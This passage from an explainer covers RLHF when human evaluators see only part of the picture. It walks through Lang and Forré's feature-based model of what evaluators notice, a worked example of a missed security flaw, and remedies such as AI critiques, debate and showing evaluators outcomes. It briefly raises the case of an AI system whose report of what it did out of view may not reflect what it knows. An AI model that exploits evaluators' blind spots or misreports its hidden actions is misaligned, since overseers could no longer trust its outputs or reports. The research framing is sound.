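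Lang and colleagues also tried this correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of a software-installation task. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of them. Learning that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained, and the researchers attribute the success to luck.

### Modelling what evaluators notice

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, and nobody could write out the table B for them. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature *i* has a true strength λᵢ in the output, a strength εᵢ that the evaluator believes it has, and a reward Rᵢ that reflects how much she likes it:

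true value = Σᵢ λᵢ · Rᵢ

evaluator's score = Σᵢ εᵢ · Rᵢ

In one of their examples, an evaluator misses a security flaw in valid code. Suppose she scores the code 1. If she never notices a flaw in anything, her scores are consistent with any attitude to flaws, including liking them. But suppose she reads a second piece of valid code, spots a flaw, and scores it −4. The observer can then infer that validity is worth 1 and a flaw is worth −5. If it knows about the flaw she missed, it can correct the first score from 1 to −4.

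Lang and Forré prove that the observer can recover the true values if the features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator thought she saw in the outputs she judged. The evaluator can therefore make mistakes about particular outputs, but she has to think she has found each relevant kind of problem at least once. A false alarm is enough, because it also shows how much she dislikes the problem.

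The observer doesn't need to know her exact list of features either. It can use a richer model, as long as that model leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true one can. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model. One copy would process the full output. A second copy would process what the evaluator saw and imitate her understanding, perhaps because it was prompted to think like a typical evaluator or was taken from an earlier stage of training. The observer would fit rewards to the second copy's features, then apply those rewards to the first copy's features.

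The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it describes the imitation as the most speculative part. A model can write what a person would say without its internal representations becoming any more like that person's understanding. If the model imitating the evaluator detects a flaw that she missed, the observer will conclude that she doesn't mind flaws.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers changed people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities and found a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred. For instance, someone may prefer a risky route because she expects the agent to handle it perfectly after training. The result supports including beliefs in models of evaluators, but it doesn't show that doing so leads to a better reward. Marklund and Van Roy, and Lang and colleagues, did find improvements,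 but with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the researchers had chosen themselves.

### Giving evaluators better information

Many researchers would rather help evaluators avoid mistakes than model the mistakes afterwards. If the evaluator sees the security flaw, the observer doesn't have to guess whether she noticed it. The observer also doesn't have to work out beliefs that differ between evaluators.

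Lang and Forré review several methods of this kind. Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive helped judges identify the truth in experiments. An evaluator could also question the system about what it did out of view, although nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers reflect the information it has.

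Evaluators can also be shown what happens next instead of having to predict it. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an automated judge scored the steps an agent took. When the judge could see only what had come before, it gave opening a microwave a score of 0.20. When it could see the whole task, in which the agent went on to heat a mug, the score rose to 0.76. This is the same problem as the door and the treasure, except that here the judge could see how things turned out. On average, seeing a step's immediate result moved that step 1.95 places in the judge's ranking, and seeing everything that followed moved it 3.30 places. A bigger change isn't necessarily an improvement, and human evaluators might change their minds less.

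Showing evaluators what happened is the safer remedy where developers can do it, because it doesn't depend on an untested model of the evaluators' beliefs. But some consequences take years to appear, and an evaluator may not understand a long proof even if she can read every line. She also has to decide whether to believe an AI model's critique, so her beliefs still affect her choice.

The two approaches can also support each other. Lang and Forré's method works only if evaluators recognise each kind of problem some of the time, and better information makes that more likely. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgments based on full information, which are harder to collect, with many easier ones based on a partial view. If the same people made both kinds of judgment about the same outputs, developers could check whether a model of their beliefs correctly predicts how their preferences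 change once they have full information.
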